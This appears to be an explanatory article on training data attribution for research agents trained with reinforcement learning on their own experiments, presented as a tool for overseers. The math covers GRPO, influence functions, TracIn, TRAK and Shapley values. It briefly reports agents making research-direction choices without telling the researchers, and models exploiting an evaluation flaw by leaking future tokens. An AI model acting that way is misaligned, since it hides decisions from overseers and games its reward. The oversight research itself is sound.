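# Training data attribution for research agents that learn from their own experiments

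## What does it mean to trace a research preference to an experiment?

Training data attribution methods estimate how a trained model would differ if its developers had removed, reweighted or changed particular training data. Most of this work concerns models that learn from a fixed collection of examples, such as labelled images or web text. AI research agents are a newer and more difficult case. They are built on large language models (LLMs), and they propose machine-learning experiments, write and run the code, and collect the results. Some developers now train agents on those results, so part of the training data consists of experiments the agent itself chose. After training, the agents favour some kinds of experiment over others, often without anyone having intended it. Tracing such a preference means finding out which past experiments produced it and how much each contributed.

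### The training loop

Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a loop of this kind in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*. An LLM, the ideator, receives a baseline codebase and proposes an improvement in ordinary language. A separate system, the executor, implements and tests the proposal. It has a coding model write ten candidate code changes in parallel, allows up to two rounds of revision for changes that do not fit the codebase, and keeps the first one that applies cleanly. It then finds free GPUs, runs the experiment and uploads the score, which only the ideator learns from.

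Si and colleagues set two tasks. In the pre-training task, an idea should lower the validation loss (the prediction error on held-out text) of a small GPT-2 model after 25 minutes of training on eight GPUs. In the post-training task, an idea should raise the accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems.

Reinforcement learning (RL) uses the scores to update the ideator's weights. The *policy* is the model under training, viewed as a probability distribution over outputs for a given prompt. A *rollout* is one output sampled from the policy and used to update it, here some reasoning followed by an idea. The *reward* is the number assigned to the rollout. Si and colleagues used validation accuracy for the post-training task and the reciprocal of the validation loss for the pre-training task, with 0 for any idea whose run failed. An *episode* is one complete attempt, from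 proposing an experiment to receiving its measured result. Here every rollout leads to an episode, but some other systems reward rollouts without running the proposed experiments. A *checkpoint* is a copy of the weights saved during training. A *seed* is the number that fixes a run's random choices, and two runs that differ only in their seeds show how much of an outcome is due to chance.

The update rule was GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which scores each rollout against others sampled for the same prompt. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, give a compact statement of it. For a prompt, the policy samples $G$ outputs with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, and output $i$ receives the *advantage*

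$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Training then adjusts the weights $\theta$ to increase the average over prompts of

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\min\left(\rho_i\hat{A}_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_i\right) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

where $\rho_i$ is the probability of the output under the current weights divided by its probability under the weights that generated it. Outputs with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The clipping limits how far a single update can profit from moving $\rho_i$ away from 1, and the last term penalises distance from a reference model.

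Under this rule, a rollout's advantage depends on the other rollouts in its group. The same experiment with the same result can push the policy towards an idea when the rest of the group did badly, and away from it when the rest did well.

Si and colleagues applied GRPO to Qwen3-30B, an open-weight model. They used one prompt per task, with groups of 256 ideas for the post-training task and 128 for the pre-training task.

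### Measuring a preference

A research preference is a measurable tendency to propose one kind of experiment rather than others in response to the same prompt. The simplest way to measure it is to sample proposals, sort them by kind and calculate each kind's share. In the pre-training task, 51 of the 128 ideas at epoch 0 involved either replacing RMSNorm with LayerNorm (both standard ways of rescaling the activations inside a network) or keeping an exponential moving average of the small model's checkpoints. By epoch 68, these two changes accounted for 119 of 128 proposals.

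The share therefore rose from 40% to 93%. For a share $p$, the log-odds are $\log(p/(1-p))$, which rose from about −0.41 to 2.58, a roughly twentyfold increase in the odds. Log-odds are useful near the extremes, where large changes in the odds look small as percentages. For example, a further move from 93% to 99% would multiply the odds by more than seven. With 128 samples, the standard error of the share is about four percentage points at the start and two at the end, so sampling noise within the run cannot account for the rise. Another seed might still have led the model to a different pair of ideas.

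Such numbers are comparable only if the prompt stays fixed. In a separate experiment without weight updates, Si and colleagues let three models search for post-training improvements and had an LLM sort 500 ideas from each. Changes to existing settings, such as the learning rate, made up 41.1% of the ideas from Claude-4.5-Sonnet, 5.0% of those from GPT-5 and 3.7% of those from Claude-4.5-Opus. Each search added the model's own earlier ideas to its later prompts, so these shares reflect both the model's tendencies and the history in its prompts.

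Attribution also needs a *target function*, which computes from the model the number to be explained. A count of sampled proposals works poorly with gradient-based methods, because a tiny change in the weights usually leaves the count unchanged. A common substitute is the log-probability that the model assigns to a fixed set of proposals of the relevant kind, which varies smoothly with the weights. How well this works depends on which proposals are in the set. If the model would never phrase a LayerNorm proposal in the chosen wording, the log-probability may change while the share of LayerNorm proposals does not.

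*AI Research Preference Models* (Foster, Al Omari and colleagues, 2026) uses "research preference" for the way an agent divides a fixed execution budget among candidates it has already generated, whereas the definition above concerns what the agent proposes in the first place. Research taste refers to the quality of the choices. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures it by how much computation a model needs to match an expert's score, and gives every model the same coding agent so that programming skill does not affect the comparison. Training can strengthen a model's research preference without improving its taste.

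### The collapse onto two ideas

Something close to that happened in the runs by Si and colleagues. Average reward rose from 0.253 to 0.343 over 40 epochs on the post-training task, and from 0.194 to 0.246 over 68 epochs on the pre-training task. The maximum reward per epoch fluctuated without a clear upward trend. Si and colleagues care more about the maximum because they think one breakthrough is worth more to science than many safe ideas.

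Their explanation begins with the reasoning before each idea, which became much shorter during training while the ideas themselves stayed about the same length. Over the first 20 epochs, the 30% of ideas with the longest reasoning consistently ran successfully less often than the 30% with the shortest. They hypothesise that longer reasoning goes with more complex ideas, which fail more often and get no reward when they do, and that the model therefore moved towards short reasoning and ideas that are easy to implement.

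The reward scale makes this plausible. The unmodified pre-training baseline reaches a loss of 3.255, which gives a reward of 0.307. The best recipe from the separate search reached 3.141, a reward of 0.318. Suppose that in a group of 128 ideas, 80 run and match the baseline and 48 fail. The GRPO formula gives each success an advantage of about 0.77 and each failure about −1.29. If one of the successes were the best recipe from the search, its advantage would be about 0.85. Nearly all of the training signal would therefore come from whether ideas ran or failed. Both averages for the pre-training task are also below 0.307, so a falling failure rate could have produced the whole increase without any idea improving.

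The evidence for the hypothesis is nonetheless a correlation between reasoning length and failure, with complexity inferred as the link. Si and colleagues came closest to an intervention when they added a bonus for longer output. The reasoning stopped shrinking, but total reward did not rise. They tested the bonus on the post-training task, whereas the counts of the two ideas come from the pre-training task, so the trial does not show whether longer reasoning would have prevented the collapse.

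Other causes could also explain these curves. Two-fifths of the proposals already belonged to the favoured kinds before any update, so RL amplified a tendency Qwen3-30B already had. The executor may also matter a good deal. On the post-training task, 84% of Claude-4.5-Sonnet's ideas ran successfully when the same model wrote the code, against 42% when GPT-5 wrote it, so an idea that looks too complex with one executor may be likely to run with another.

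In *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026), two models interpreted this evidence differently when asked to choose the most promising follow-up to the findings. Opus 4.5 concluded from the overall execution rate of more than 90% that execution was no longer the problem, and chose to change the learning objective. GPT-OSS 120B pointed to the lower rate among complex ideas and chose to improve the executor, as the human researchers had. The 90% figure comes from Claude models implementing their own pre-training ideas, so it only weakly supports Opus 4.5's choice.

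All of these accounts concern the run as a whole, and none of them names an episode. The pre-training run produced about 8,700 ideas over its 68 epochs. To trace the preference would be to pick out some of those and make a counterfactual claim about them. Let $f$ be the target function, $\theta$ the final weights, and $\theta_{-z}$ the final weights after a repeat of the training without episode $z$. The *leave-one-out effect* of $z$ is

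$$f(\theta_{-z}) - f(\theta).$$

If $f$ is the log-odds of the two favoured ideas, and leaving an episode out of training clearly lowers $f$, then the preference would have been weaker without that episode. Influence functions use gradients to estimate this change without repeating the training.

Retraining with a new seed would change $f$ even if no episodes were removed, so the effect of removing an episode has to be distinguishable from that variation. And when hundreds of episodes test nearly the same idea, removing any one of them may have almost no effect, even though together they produced the preference. It then makes more sense to measure the effect of removing a group, such as all the successful LayerNorm runs from the first ten epochs.

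### Where past experiments act

So far, experiments have shaped preferences through the **weights**. Training turns a result into a reward and uses the reward to update the weights, and the effect persists after the record of the experiment is gone. That effect is also mixed with the effects of every other rollout, so finding it takes an attribution method.

Experience can also shape a preference through the prompt. The evolutionary search by Si and colleagues never changed the model's weights. Its prompts contained ideas from earlier rounds, either successful ones for the model to combine or a random selection for it to depart from. On the post-training task, Claude-4.5-Sonnet found early that a plain policy gradient without clipping beat the standard GRPO objective, and it used this finding in all later rounds. An observer counting its proposals would see a strong preference, and could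 test whether it came from the earlier results by deleting those records from the prompt and sampling again.

Other systems store such experience for longer. In *Experimental Experience Modeling for Autonomous Research*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distil past experiments into a growing library that helps an agent decide which experiments are worth running. The agents in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) carry code, hypotheses and procedures from one task to the next. This carryover made research more efficient on average across five agents and nine families of tasks, but only Sonnet 4.6 kept a substantial advantage under the stricter controls, so the same stored experience can evidently affect different models quite differently.

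An experiment can also shape an agent's preferences less visibly, through the model that supplies the reward. Running every proposed experiment takes a lot of compute, so in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) reward most proposals with the predictions of a research world model. This is a frozen LLM that estimates an experiment's result from records of earlier experiments, each of which gives a task, the change that someone tried and its measured result. *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models* (2026) describes a related design, in which a small stream of real results corrects the learned reward during training. A record that the reward model uses can change the rewards of thousands of rollouts, even if it was never a rollout in the agent's own training. An attribution method that scores only rollouts would miss that record.

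A reward model can learn from data other than experiments. Tong and colleagues train an idea-proposing model with rewards from a judge trained on citation counts for about 720,000 pairs of papers. If the idea-proposing model came to prefer some kind of project, tracing that preference would lead back to what other scientists had chosen to cite.

A single experiment can also affect later ideas by more than one route. In one side trial, Si and colleagues added executed ideas from the previous epoch to the prompt during RL. An experiment could then change the weights through its reward and also influence the next batch of ideas by appearing in the prompt. Anyone who claims that an experiment caused a preference needs to specify which routes the claim covers.

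### Why an overseer would want the cause

Si and colleagues asked their model for ideas that would improve a baseline. They did not ask for LayerNorm, and their reward function had no term for it. An overseer who checked the prompt, the reward and the evaluation code before training would have found nothing to suggest that nine in ten proposals would become one of two ideas.

The practical stakes are still limited. *rTaste* (2026) cites a risk assessment by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, which found no evidence that any of four frontier laboratories relied on agents to set research agendas or make budget decisions. But the case for delegating such decisions is getting stronger. Opus 5.5, the best of the 20 models that Jaffe and Sherburn tested, used compute for experiments 2.3 times as efficiently as the human experts in their study (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

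Researchers who already delegate work to agents can find it hard to see what an agent decided. *Atlas* (2026), which examines how researchers make sense of long agent runs, reports that agents made consequential choices about research direction without telling the researchers. One participant discovered by accident that an experiment had a hard-coded limit of 20 samples instead of 2,000.

In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), several copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked in parallel on one alignment problem. When the copies had no distinct starting points, they quickly settled on similar ideas and made much less progress. They shared their findings through a forum, so training on the results did not cause this convergence, but it shows how a common tendency can narrow a whole research programme. Anthropic also warns that ideas from such systems could become very hard for people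 to verify, and calls this possible outcome an "alien science".

Knowing the cause of a preference would help an overseer decide what to do about it. If crashes had taught the model to avoid complex ideas, the overseer might improve the executor and train the model again. If a flaw in the evaluation had rewarded a shortcut, the overseer would want to find and remove the episodes that exploited the flaw. Si and colleagues ran into this risk while developing the pre-training task, when models several times changed the attention mechanism in ways that leaked future tokens. If the preference was largely present before RL, removing episodes would achieve little. Some preferences may need no correction. Averaging checkpoints, for example, was also part of the best pre-training recipe in the separate search.

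## How do attribution methods score a training example?

Measuring the leave-one-out effect of every idea in Si and colleagues' pre-training run would take about 8,700 more runs, or several times that many to average out the effect of the seed. Gradient-based attribution methods instead use the existing run to score each training example, based on how the example's loss and the target function respond to small changes in the weights. Researchers developed most of these methods for a fixed collection of examples, which is also the easiest setting in which to explain them.

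### From leave-one-out to a derivative

Influence functions come from robust statistics, where statisticians used them in the 1970s to find the data points on which a fitted model depends most. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought them to modern machine learning. Their derivation starts with $n$ examples $z_1, \dots, z_n$, a loss $L(z,\theta)$ for each example, and weights $\hat\theta$ that minimise the average loss

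$$R(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(z_i,\theta).$$

Each example has a weight of $1/n$ in this average. Koh and Liang add a small amount $\epsilon$ to the weight of one example $z$ and consider the new minimum:

$$\hat\theta_\epsilon = \arg\min_\theta\ \left[R(\theta) + \epsilon L(z,\theta)\right].$$

Setting $\epsilon = 0$ gives the original model, and $\epsilon = -1/n$ removes $z$ altogether. At the new minimum the gradient is zero, so

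$$\nabla R(\hat\theta_\epsilon) + \epsilon\nabla L(z,\hat\theta_\epsilon) = 0.$$

If $\epsilon$ is small, the weights move only by a small amount $\Delta = \hat\theta_\epsilon - \hat\theta$. A first-order Taylor expansion then gives $\nabla R(\hat\theta_\epsilon) \approx \nabla R(\hat\theta) + H\Delta$, where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $R$ at $\hat\theta$. The term $\nabla R(\hat\theta)$ is zero because $\hat\theta$ is itself a minimum. Dropping everything of order $\epsilon^2$ leaves

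$$\Delta \approx -\epsilon H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta).$$

Putting in $\epsilon = -1/n$ and applying the chain rule to the target function $f$ gives the influence estimate of the leave-one-out effect:

$$f(\theta_{-z}) - f(\hat\theta) \approx \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla f(\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta).$$

A positive value means removing $z$ would raise $f$. Some papers reverse the sign, so a positive score means $z$ raised $f$.

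Training on an example $z$ moves the weights against its gradient $\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$, so removing the example lets them move along it. The gradient tends to be large when the model fits the example badly. In logistic regression, for instance, it is proportional to the probability that the model gives to the wrong label, so outliers can have a large influence.

The inverse Hessian accounts for how strongly the other training examples constrain the weights. Removing an example changes the weights little in directions where the average loss rises steeply, but an example with a gradient of the same size moves them much further in directions where the loss is nearly flat.

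The target gradient $\nabla f(\hat\theta)$ indicates which changes to the weights affect the behaviour $f$ measures. An example may shift the weights a long way and still score zero if the shift leaves $f$ unchanged.

Koh and Liang showed why the Hessian is necessary with a logistic regression that distinguishes handwritten 1s from 7s. When they left the Hessian out, every training image with the same label as the test image appeared helpful, but only because pixel values are never negative, so the dot product of two images is never negative either. The full formula scored many of those images as harmful.

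### A worked example

For example, suppose a model with one parameter predicts $y$ as $\theta x$, with loss $\tfrac12(y-\theta x)^2$. The training set has four points $(x,y)$, which are A = (1, 3), B = (1, 4), C = (1, 5) and D = (3, 4). Least squares gives $\hat\theta = \sum xy/\sum x^2 = 24/12 = 2$. At $\hat\theta$, the Hessian is $12/4 = 3$ and each point's gradient is $-x(y-2x)$. The target function is the prediction at $x=2$, $f(\theta)=2\theta$, which equals 4 at $\hat\theta$ and has gradient 2.

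For D, the example gradient is $-3(4-6)=6$, and the influence estimate is $\tfrac14\cdot 2\cdot\tfrac13\cdot 6 = 1$. Retraining without D gives $\theta = 12/3 = 4$ and $f = 8$, a change of 4 in $f$.

| Point removed | Example gradient | Estimated change in $f$ | Exact change in $f$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (1, 3) | −1 | −0.167 | −0.182 |
| B (1, 4) | −2 | −0.333 | −0.364 |
| C (1, 5) | −3 | −0.500 | −0.545 |
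| D (3, 4) | 6 | 1.000 | 4.000 |

The estimates have the right signs and the right order. They are about 8% too small for A, B and C, but for D the estimate is only a quarter of the true effect. The errors arise because the formula uses the Hessian of the full training set, which still includes the removed point's curvature. D contributes 9 of the 12 units in $\sum x^2$, so removing it leaves only a quarter of the curvature. D's share, 0.75, is its *leverage*. In least squares, the exact effect is the estimate divided by one minus the leverage, so D's true effect is $1/0.25 = 4$ times its estimate.

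With thousands of similar examples, each one has very little leverage. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) starts from a formula for logistic regression that includes a correction for leverage, but leaves the correction out because it had little effect on the estimates. But an experiment unlike any other in an agent's run could be in D's position, and such experiments may be the ones an overseer most wants to know about.

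Summing scores can also understate the effect of a group. The estimates for A, B and C sum to −1, but removing all three lowers $f$ by 1.33. The survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) reports the same tendency for coherent groups in real datasets, although the summed scores usually ranked the groups well.

### What the formula estimates in an unfinished network

Least squares has a single minimum, and the fitted parameter is exactly at that minimum. In a large network, many settings of the weights may fit the data equally well, and developers usually stop training before reaching any of them. The Hessian can then have zero or negative eigenvalues, and its inverse may not exist. Researchers therefore tend to replace $H$ with $G + \lambda I$. $G$ is the Gauss–Newton matrix, an approximation to the Hessian that has no negative eigenvalues under the usual losses. The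 positive damping constant $\lambda$ makes the sum invertible.

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, worked out what the resulting scores estimate. Let $\theta^s$ be the weights at which training stopped, and let $y_i(\theta)$ be the network's output on example $i$. The score approximates the effect of moving from $\theta^s$ to the weights that minimise

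$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n D_i\big(y_i(\theta),\,y_i(\theta^s)\big) - \frac1n L(z,\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta-\theta^s\|^2.$$

The middle term raises the loss on $z$, as if the network were to unlearn it. The last term keeps the weights close to where they were. $D_i$ is a Bregman divergence, which measures how far the loss at a new output lies above the straight-line approximation at the old one:

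$$D_i(y,y^s) = \ell_i(y)-\ell_i(y^s)-\nabla \ell_i(y^s)^\top(y-y^s),$$

where $\ell_i$ is the loss on example $i$ as a function of the output. This term keeps the network's other predictions as they were. With cross-entropy loss, it has the same effect as training on the network's own predicted probabilities in place of the original labels. Bae and colleagues named the solution the *proximal Bregman response function* (PBRF). As *Steering by Influence* (2026) puts it, the damped Gauss–Newton formula gives the exact influence for this objective, so it need not be seen as a poor approximation to something else.

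Retraining from scratch differs from this because it starts from the initial weights, can end far from $\theta^s$, and may fit the remaining examples better than the original run did. Bae and colleagues found that these differences mattered far more than numerical error. In a small fully connected network trained on handwritten digits, the influence estimates had a correlation of 0.98 with the PBRF, 0.22 with retraining from the final weights and −0.55 with retraining from scratch. Each experiment removed only 20 randomly chosen examples, one at a time, so the two low figures are imprecise, but both are far below 0.98.

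Koh and Liang had earlier reported a correlation of 0.86 between estimated and actual effects in a network that had not converged. But they retrained from the existing weights and tested only the 100 examples with the largest estimated influence.

Bae and colleagues argue that the PBRF is good enough for jobs such as finding mislabelled examples. Its difference from retraining without the example matters more when the aim is to explain a research preference. A high score is evidence that the finished agent would lose some of its preference if it unlearned the episode and otherwise stayed the same. But an agent that never had the episode might still have acquired the preference from another one.

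### Following the optimization path

Other methods use the record of training. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Pruthi, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduced TracIn, which credits an example with the changes in the target function during the steps that used it. If step $t$ of gradient descent uses only $z$ and has learning rate $\eta_t$, the weights change by $-\eta_t\nabla L(z,\theta_t)$. The target function then changes by approximately $-\eta_t\nabla f(\theta_t)^\top\nabla L(z,\theta_t)$, and TracIn adds up these changes over all the steps that used $z$.

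This doesn't require the model to be at a minimum of the loss, and it doesn't need a Hessian. Before the approximation, the scores of all the examples add up exactly to the change in $f$ over the whole run. The approximation is good for small steps. In a digit classifier, Pruthi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.978 between predicted and actual changes in loss from one step to the next.

Few developers save the weights after every step, so the practical version uses $k$ checkpoints:

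$$\mathrm{TracInCP}(z) = -\sum_{i=1}^{k}\eta_i\,\nabla f(\theta_{t_i})^\top\nabla L(z,\theta_{t_i}).$$

The formula scores $z$ as if training had used it at every checkpoint, which is reasonable when training passes through the same data many times. But if an agent learned from a rollout only once, in epoch 3, the formula still includes a term for a checkpoint at epoch 60, when training did not use that rollout.

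A dot product can be large because two gradients point the same way or simply because one of them is long. Suppose the target gradient is (1, 0). An example with gradient (30, 40) has a dot product of 30 with it, and an example with gradient (2, 0) has a dot product of only 2, despite pointing in exactly the target's direction. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* notes that gradient lengths can vary by several orders of magnitude across a training set, so that the same badly fitted or abnormal examples appear influential for every target. Hammoudeh and Lowd's renormalised version of TracIn divides by the lengths:

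$$-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\eta_i\,\frac{\nabla f(\theta_{t_i})^\top\nabla L(z,\theta_{t_i})}{\|\nabla f(\theta_{t_i})\|\,\|\nabla L(z,\theta_{t_i})\|}.$$

Each fraction is the cosine of the angle between the gradients, which in the example above is 0.6 for (30, 40) and 1 for (2, 0). Renormalising makes it easier to find examples that bear specifically on the target, but it discards the length of the gradient, which is part of the example's effect. In GRPO, for example, a rollout's contribution to the policy gradient is proportional to its advantage, and taking the cosine would keep the sign of the advantage but discard its size.

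TracIn also ignores what happens to an update afterwards, when later training may preserve it or wipe it out. *Unrolled differentiation* carries each change forward to the end of the run. Under plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), a small displacement $v$ in the weights becomes $(I-\eta_t H_t)v$ after step $t$, where $H_t$ is the Hessian for that step's batch. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, give the effect of removing $z$ from the update at step $s$ of a run with $T$ steps. Written for a general target function, it is

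$$f(\theta'_T)-f(\theta_T)\approx \eta_s\,\nabla f(\theta_T)^\top\Big[\prod_{t=s+1}^{T-1}(I-\eta_tH_t)\Big]\nabla L(z,\theta_s),$$

divided by the batch size if the update averages over a batch. All the other updates use the same data as before.

The least-squares example shows how the unrolled estimate relates to influence functions. Suppose gradient descent on all four points is near $\theta=2$ and has a learning rate of 0.1. The Hessian is 3, so each step keeps $1-0.3=70\%$ of any earlier displacement. Removing D adds a displacement of about $0.1\times 6/4=0.15$ per step. After two steps the total is $0.15 + 0.7\times0.15 = 0.255$, and with more steps it approaches $0.15/0.3=0.5$, which is the influence estimate for $\theta$ and half the value for $f$ in the table. In a short run, the unrolled estimate is smaller because the weights have had fewer steps to move.

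*Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) gives a general derivation of the connection, in which $K$ steps at learning rate $\eta$ have roughly the same effect as a damping constant of $\lambda = 1/(\eta K)$. The paper's method, SOURCE, splits a training run into a few segments and treats the average gradient and curvature as constant within each one. It needs only a few checkpoints (six in the paper's experiments) and can distinguish an example's effect early in training from its effect later.

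If every $H_t$ were zero, the unrolled formula would reduce to TracIn with the target gradient taken from the final weights. But Bae and colleagues found that good predictions depended on an accurate approximation of the curvature. The formula also has to match the optimiser. Most developers of large models use AdamW instead of plain SGD. Deng and colleagues found that the SGD formula gave clearly worse estimates for models trained with AdamW, and then derived a version for it.

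### Dividing credit among near-copies

When a run collapses onto two ideas, many of its episodes are nearly identical, and attribution methods differ in how they credit them. TracIn gives each near-copy full credit for its own updates. Pruthi and colleagues consider this an advantage over leave-one-out, which can score every near-copy close to zero.

TRAK divides the credit. Park and colleagues approximate the network as a linear function of its weights around their final values. This turns classification into a logistic regression whose inputs are gradients. A random matrix $P$ then compresses each gradient from millions of numbers to $k$ numbers, $\phi(z)=P^\top\nabla s(z,\hat\theta)$, where $s$ is the log-odds that the model gives to the correct output. The score of training example $z_i$ for a target example $z$ is

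$$\tau_i = \phi(z)^\top(\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1}\phi(z_i)\,(1-p_i),$$

where the rows of $\Phi$ are the compressed gradients of all the training examples and $p_i$ is the probability of the correct output for $z_i$. Park and colleagues average the components of this score over several models, each trained on a random part of the data, and set small scores to zero.

The matrix $(\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1}$ takes the place of the inverse Hessian. It *whitens* the gradients, meaning it scales down directions that are common in the training set. Suppose that 99 examples have the compressed gradient (1, 0), one has (0, 1), and the target has (1, 1). Plain dot products give all 100 examples a score of 1. Ignoring the factor $1-p_i$, the whitened products give 1/99 to each of the 99 copies and 1 to the single example. If the 99 were LayerNorm experiments, an overseer looking only at individual scores might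 conclude that none of them mattered much.

The compression can reduce accuracy. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) examines the approximations one at a time and finds that the linear approximation preserves much of the ranking, while compressing too far reduces accuracy more. In one test, TRAK's highest-ranked example matched the reference ranking in 68% of cases with $k=1350$ and in 26% with $k=450$.

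*Data Shapley* (2019) deals with copies by averaging over training sets of every size. If $V(S)$ is the outcome of training on a subset $S$ of the full set $D$, the value of example $i$ is

$$\frac1n\sum_{S\subseteq D\setminus\{i\}}\binom{n-1}{|S|}^{-1}\big[V(S\cup\{i\})-V(S)\big].$$

If two identical episodes are each enough to produce a preference, $V$ is 0 with neither and 1 with one or both. Each episode has a leave-one-out effect of zero but a Shapley value of one half. Calculating Shapley values exactly requires training a model on each of the $2^n$ subsets. A common sampling method takes about $n^2$ training runs, or about 76 million for 8,700 ideas.

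### Checking scores against retraining

Since the methods estimate different quantities, researchers need a common test. The usual one is the *linear datamodeling score* (LDS), which Park and colleagues introduced. It compares predicted and observed outcomes for random subsets $S_1,\dots,S_m$ of the training data. The prediction for a subset is the sum of the scores of its members, with the sign chosen so that a positive score means that the example raises $f$. The observed outcome is the value of $f$ after training on that subset. The LDS is the Spearman rank correlation between the two:

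$$\mathrm{LDS}=\rho\Big(\big\{f(\theta(S_j))\big\}_{j=1}^{m},\ \big\{\textstyle\sum_{i\in S_j}\tau_i\big\}_{j=1}^{m}\Big).$$

Park and colleagues use 100 subsets, each containing half the data, and average five training runs for each subset to reduce the effect of chance. They then average the LDS over 2,000 test examples.

The four-point example has six subsets of two points. With the sign reversed, the influence scores are 0.167 for A, 0.333 for B, 0.5 for C and −1 for D. The cosine version keeps only the signs, because the model has a single parameter.

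| Training subset | Observed $f$ | Sum of influence scores | Sum of cosine scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, D | 3.0 | −0.83 | 0 |
| B, D | 3.2 | −0.67 | 0 |
| C, D | 3.4 | −0.50 | 0 |
| A, B | 7.0 | 0.50 | 2 |
| A, C | 8.0 | 0.67 | 2 |
| B, C | 9.0 | 0.83 | 2 |

The influence scores rank the subsets correctly, for an LDS of 1. The cosine scores separate subsets with D from those without it but cannot rank the subsets within each group, and their LDS is 0.88. The influence scores get a perfect LDS despite the fourfold error for D because a rank correlation depends on the order of the scores, not their size. A high LDS is therefore weak support for a claim that one episode accounts for, say, half of a preference.

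Summing scores also assumes that effects are additive, as *STRIDE* (Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues, 2026) states explicitly. The two identical episodes violate this assumption. Removing either one alone has no effect, but removing both has an effect of 1, so no pair of individual scores can predict all three results.

### Turning a research preference into a target function

Most of this work explains a model's loss or its prediction on one example. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) applies influence functions to a preference, the tendency of small language models to favour grammatical sentences over ungrammatical ones. Each test item is a pair of sentences that differ in a single grammatical feature. Accuracy on these pairs has the same drawback as a count of proposals, so the paper uses the *margin*, which is the log-probability of the grammatical sentence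 minus that of the ungrammatical one.

The same construction works for research proposals. For a prompt $q$, a proposal $a$ of the favoured kind and an alternative $b$, let

$$f(\theta)=\log\pi_\theta(a\mid q)-\log\pi_\theta(b\mid q).$$

The gradient of the difference between the log-probabilities of proposals $a$ and $b$ is the difference between their individual gradients, and it can be used directly in the influence formula or its variants. Taking the difference removes effects common to both proposals. For example, an episode that taught the agent a tidier format might make both $a$ and $b$ more likely without affecting the choice between them. The comparison is cleaner still when the two proposals differ only in the proposed change and have similar wording and length.

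Dai and colleagues average over many pairs and convert each margin $m$ into the loss $-\log\sigma(m)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Each pair then has a weight of $\sigma(-m)$ in the gradient, which is 0.5 for a margin of 0 and about 0.05 for a margin of 3. The scores therefore depend mostly on pairs where the model's preference is weak or wrong. An agent that makes the same two proposals nine times out of ten would have large margins on most pairs, so those pairs would have almost no weight. The plain margin is a better target for explaining a preference that is already strong.

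The experiment also used separate pairs for scoring and testing. For each grammatical phenomenon, the model was retrained without the 60,000 highest-scoring sentences that did not contain that phenomenon. Accuracy on the test pairs fell by a median of about 12 percentage points more than it did after removing a matched random group. This is direct evidence that the margin can identify data that matter for a preference, at least for groups of that size.

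The wording of hand-picked proposals may not be the agent's own. Sampling the proposals from the agent avoids this problem. Let $p$ be the probability that the agent makes a proposal of the favoured kind, and let $y$ be a complete rollout, including the reasoning before the idea. Unlike a count of samples, $p$ varies smoothly with the weights, and

$$\nabla\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid q)\mid \text{favoured}\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid q)\mid\text{other}\big].$$

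The gradient of the log-odds of the favoured kind therefore equals the average gradient for favoured rollouts minus the average for the others. Both averages have to come from rollouts of the model under study. If the model strongly favours one kind, it produces few rollouts of the other, which makes that average hard to estimate. At epoch 68 of the pre-training run by Si and colleagues, only nine of the 128 proposals were not of the favoured kind.

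## Can the scores be computed for large models and long episodes?

The least-squares example had one parameter, so its Hessian was a single number. A model with 30 billion parameters has a Hessian with $9\times10^{20}$ entries, which would fill 3.6 billion terabytes at four bytes each. Inverting it would take on the order of $2.7\times10^{31}$ operations, or about 850 million years on a processor that performs $10^{15}$ operations per second.

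The gradients are a smaller problem, but still a serious one. Each episode has its own gradient, with one number for every weight. For a model with 30 billion weights, that is 60 GB at two bytes per number, so 100,000 episodes would need 6 petabytes of storage. Current research agents train on fewer episodes than that. At the same 60 GB each, the 8,700 ideas in the pre-training run by Si and colleagues would need about 520 terabytes. *Scientist World* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter agent with GRPO on 1,500 ideas that already had scores, and storing one gradient per idea would take 24 terabytes.

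Computing the gradients also takes a forward and a backward pass over every episode, which is about as much computation as training on the same data once. Most of the remedies below shrink the Hessian or the stored gradients but don't reduce this computation.

### Approximating the curvature

Software can multiply the target gradient by the inverse Hessian once, giving a vector $v=(G+\lambda I)^{-1}\nabla f$, and then take the dot product of $v$ with each episode's gradient. In this order, the work on the Hessian does not grow with the number of episodes.

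*Kronecker-factored approximate curvature* (K-FAC) makes $v$ affordable. Take one layer with $M$ inputs and $P$ outputs. For a single token, the gradient of the layer's weights is $g a^\top$, where $a$ is the layer's input and $g$ is the gradient at its output. K-FAC treats each layer separately and assumes that $a$ and $g$ vary independently, which gives

$$G_{\text{layer}}\approx A\otimes S,\qquad A=\mathbb{E}[aa^\top],\quad S=\mathbb{E}[gg^\top].$$

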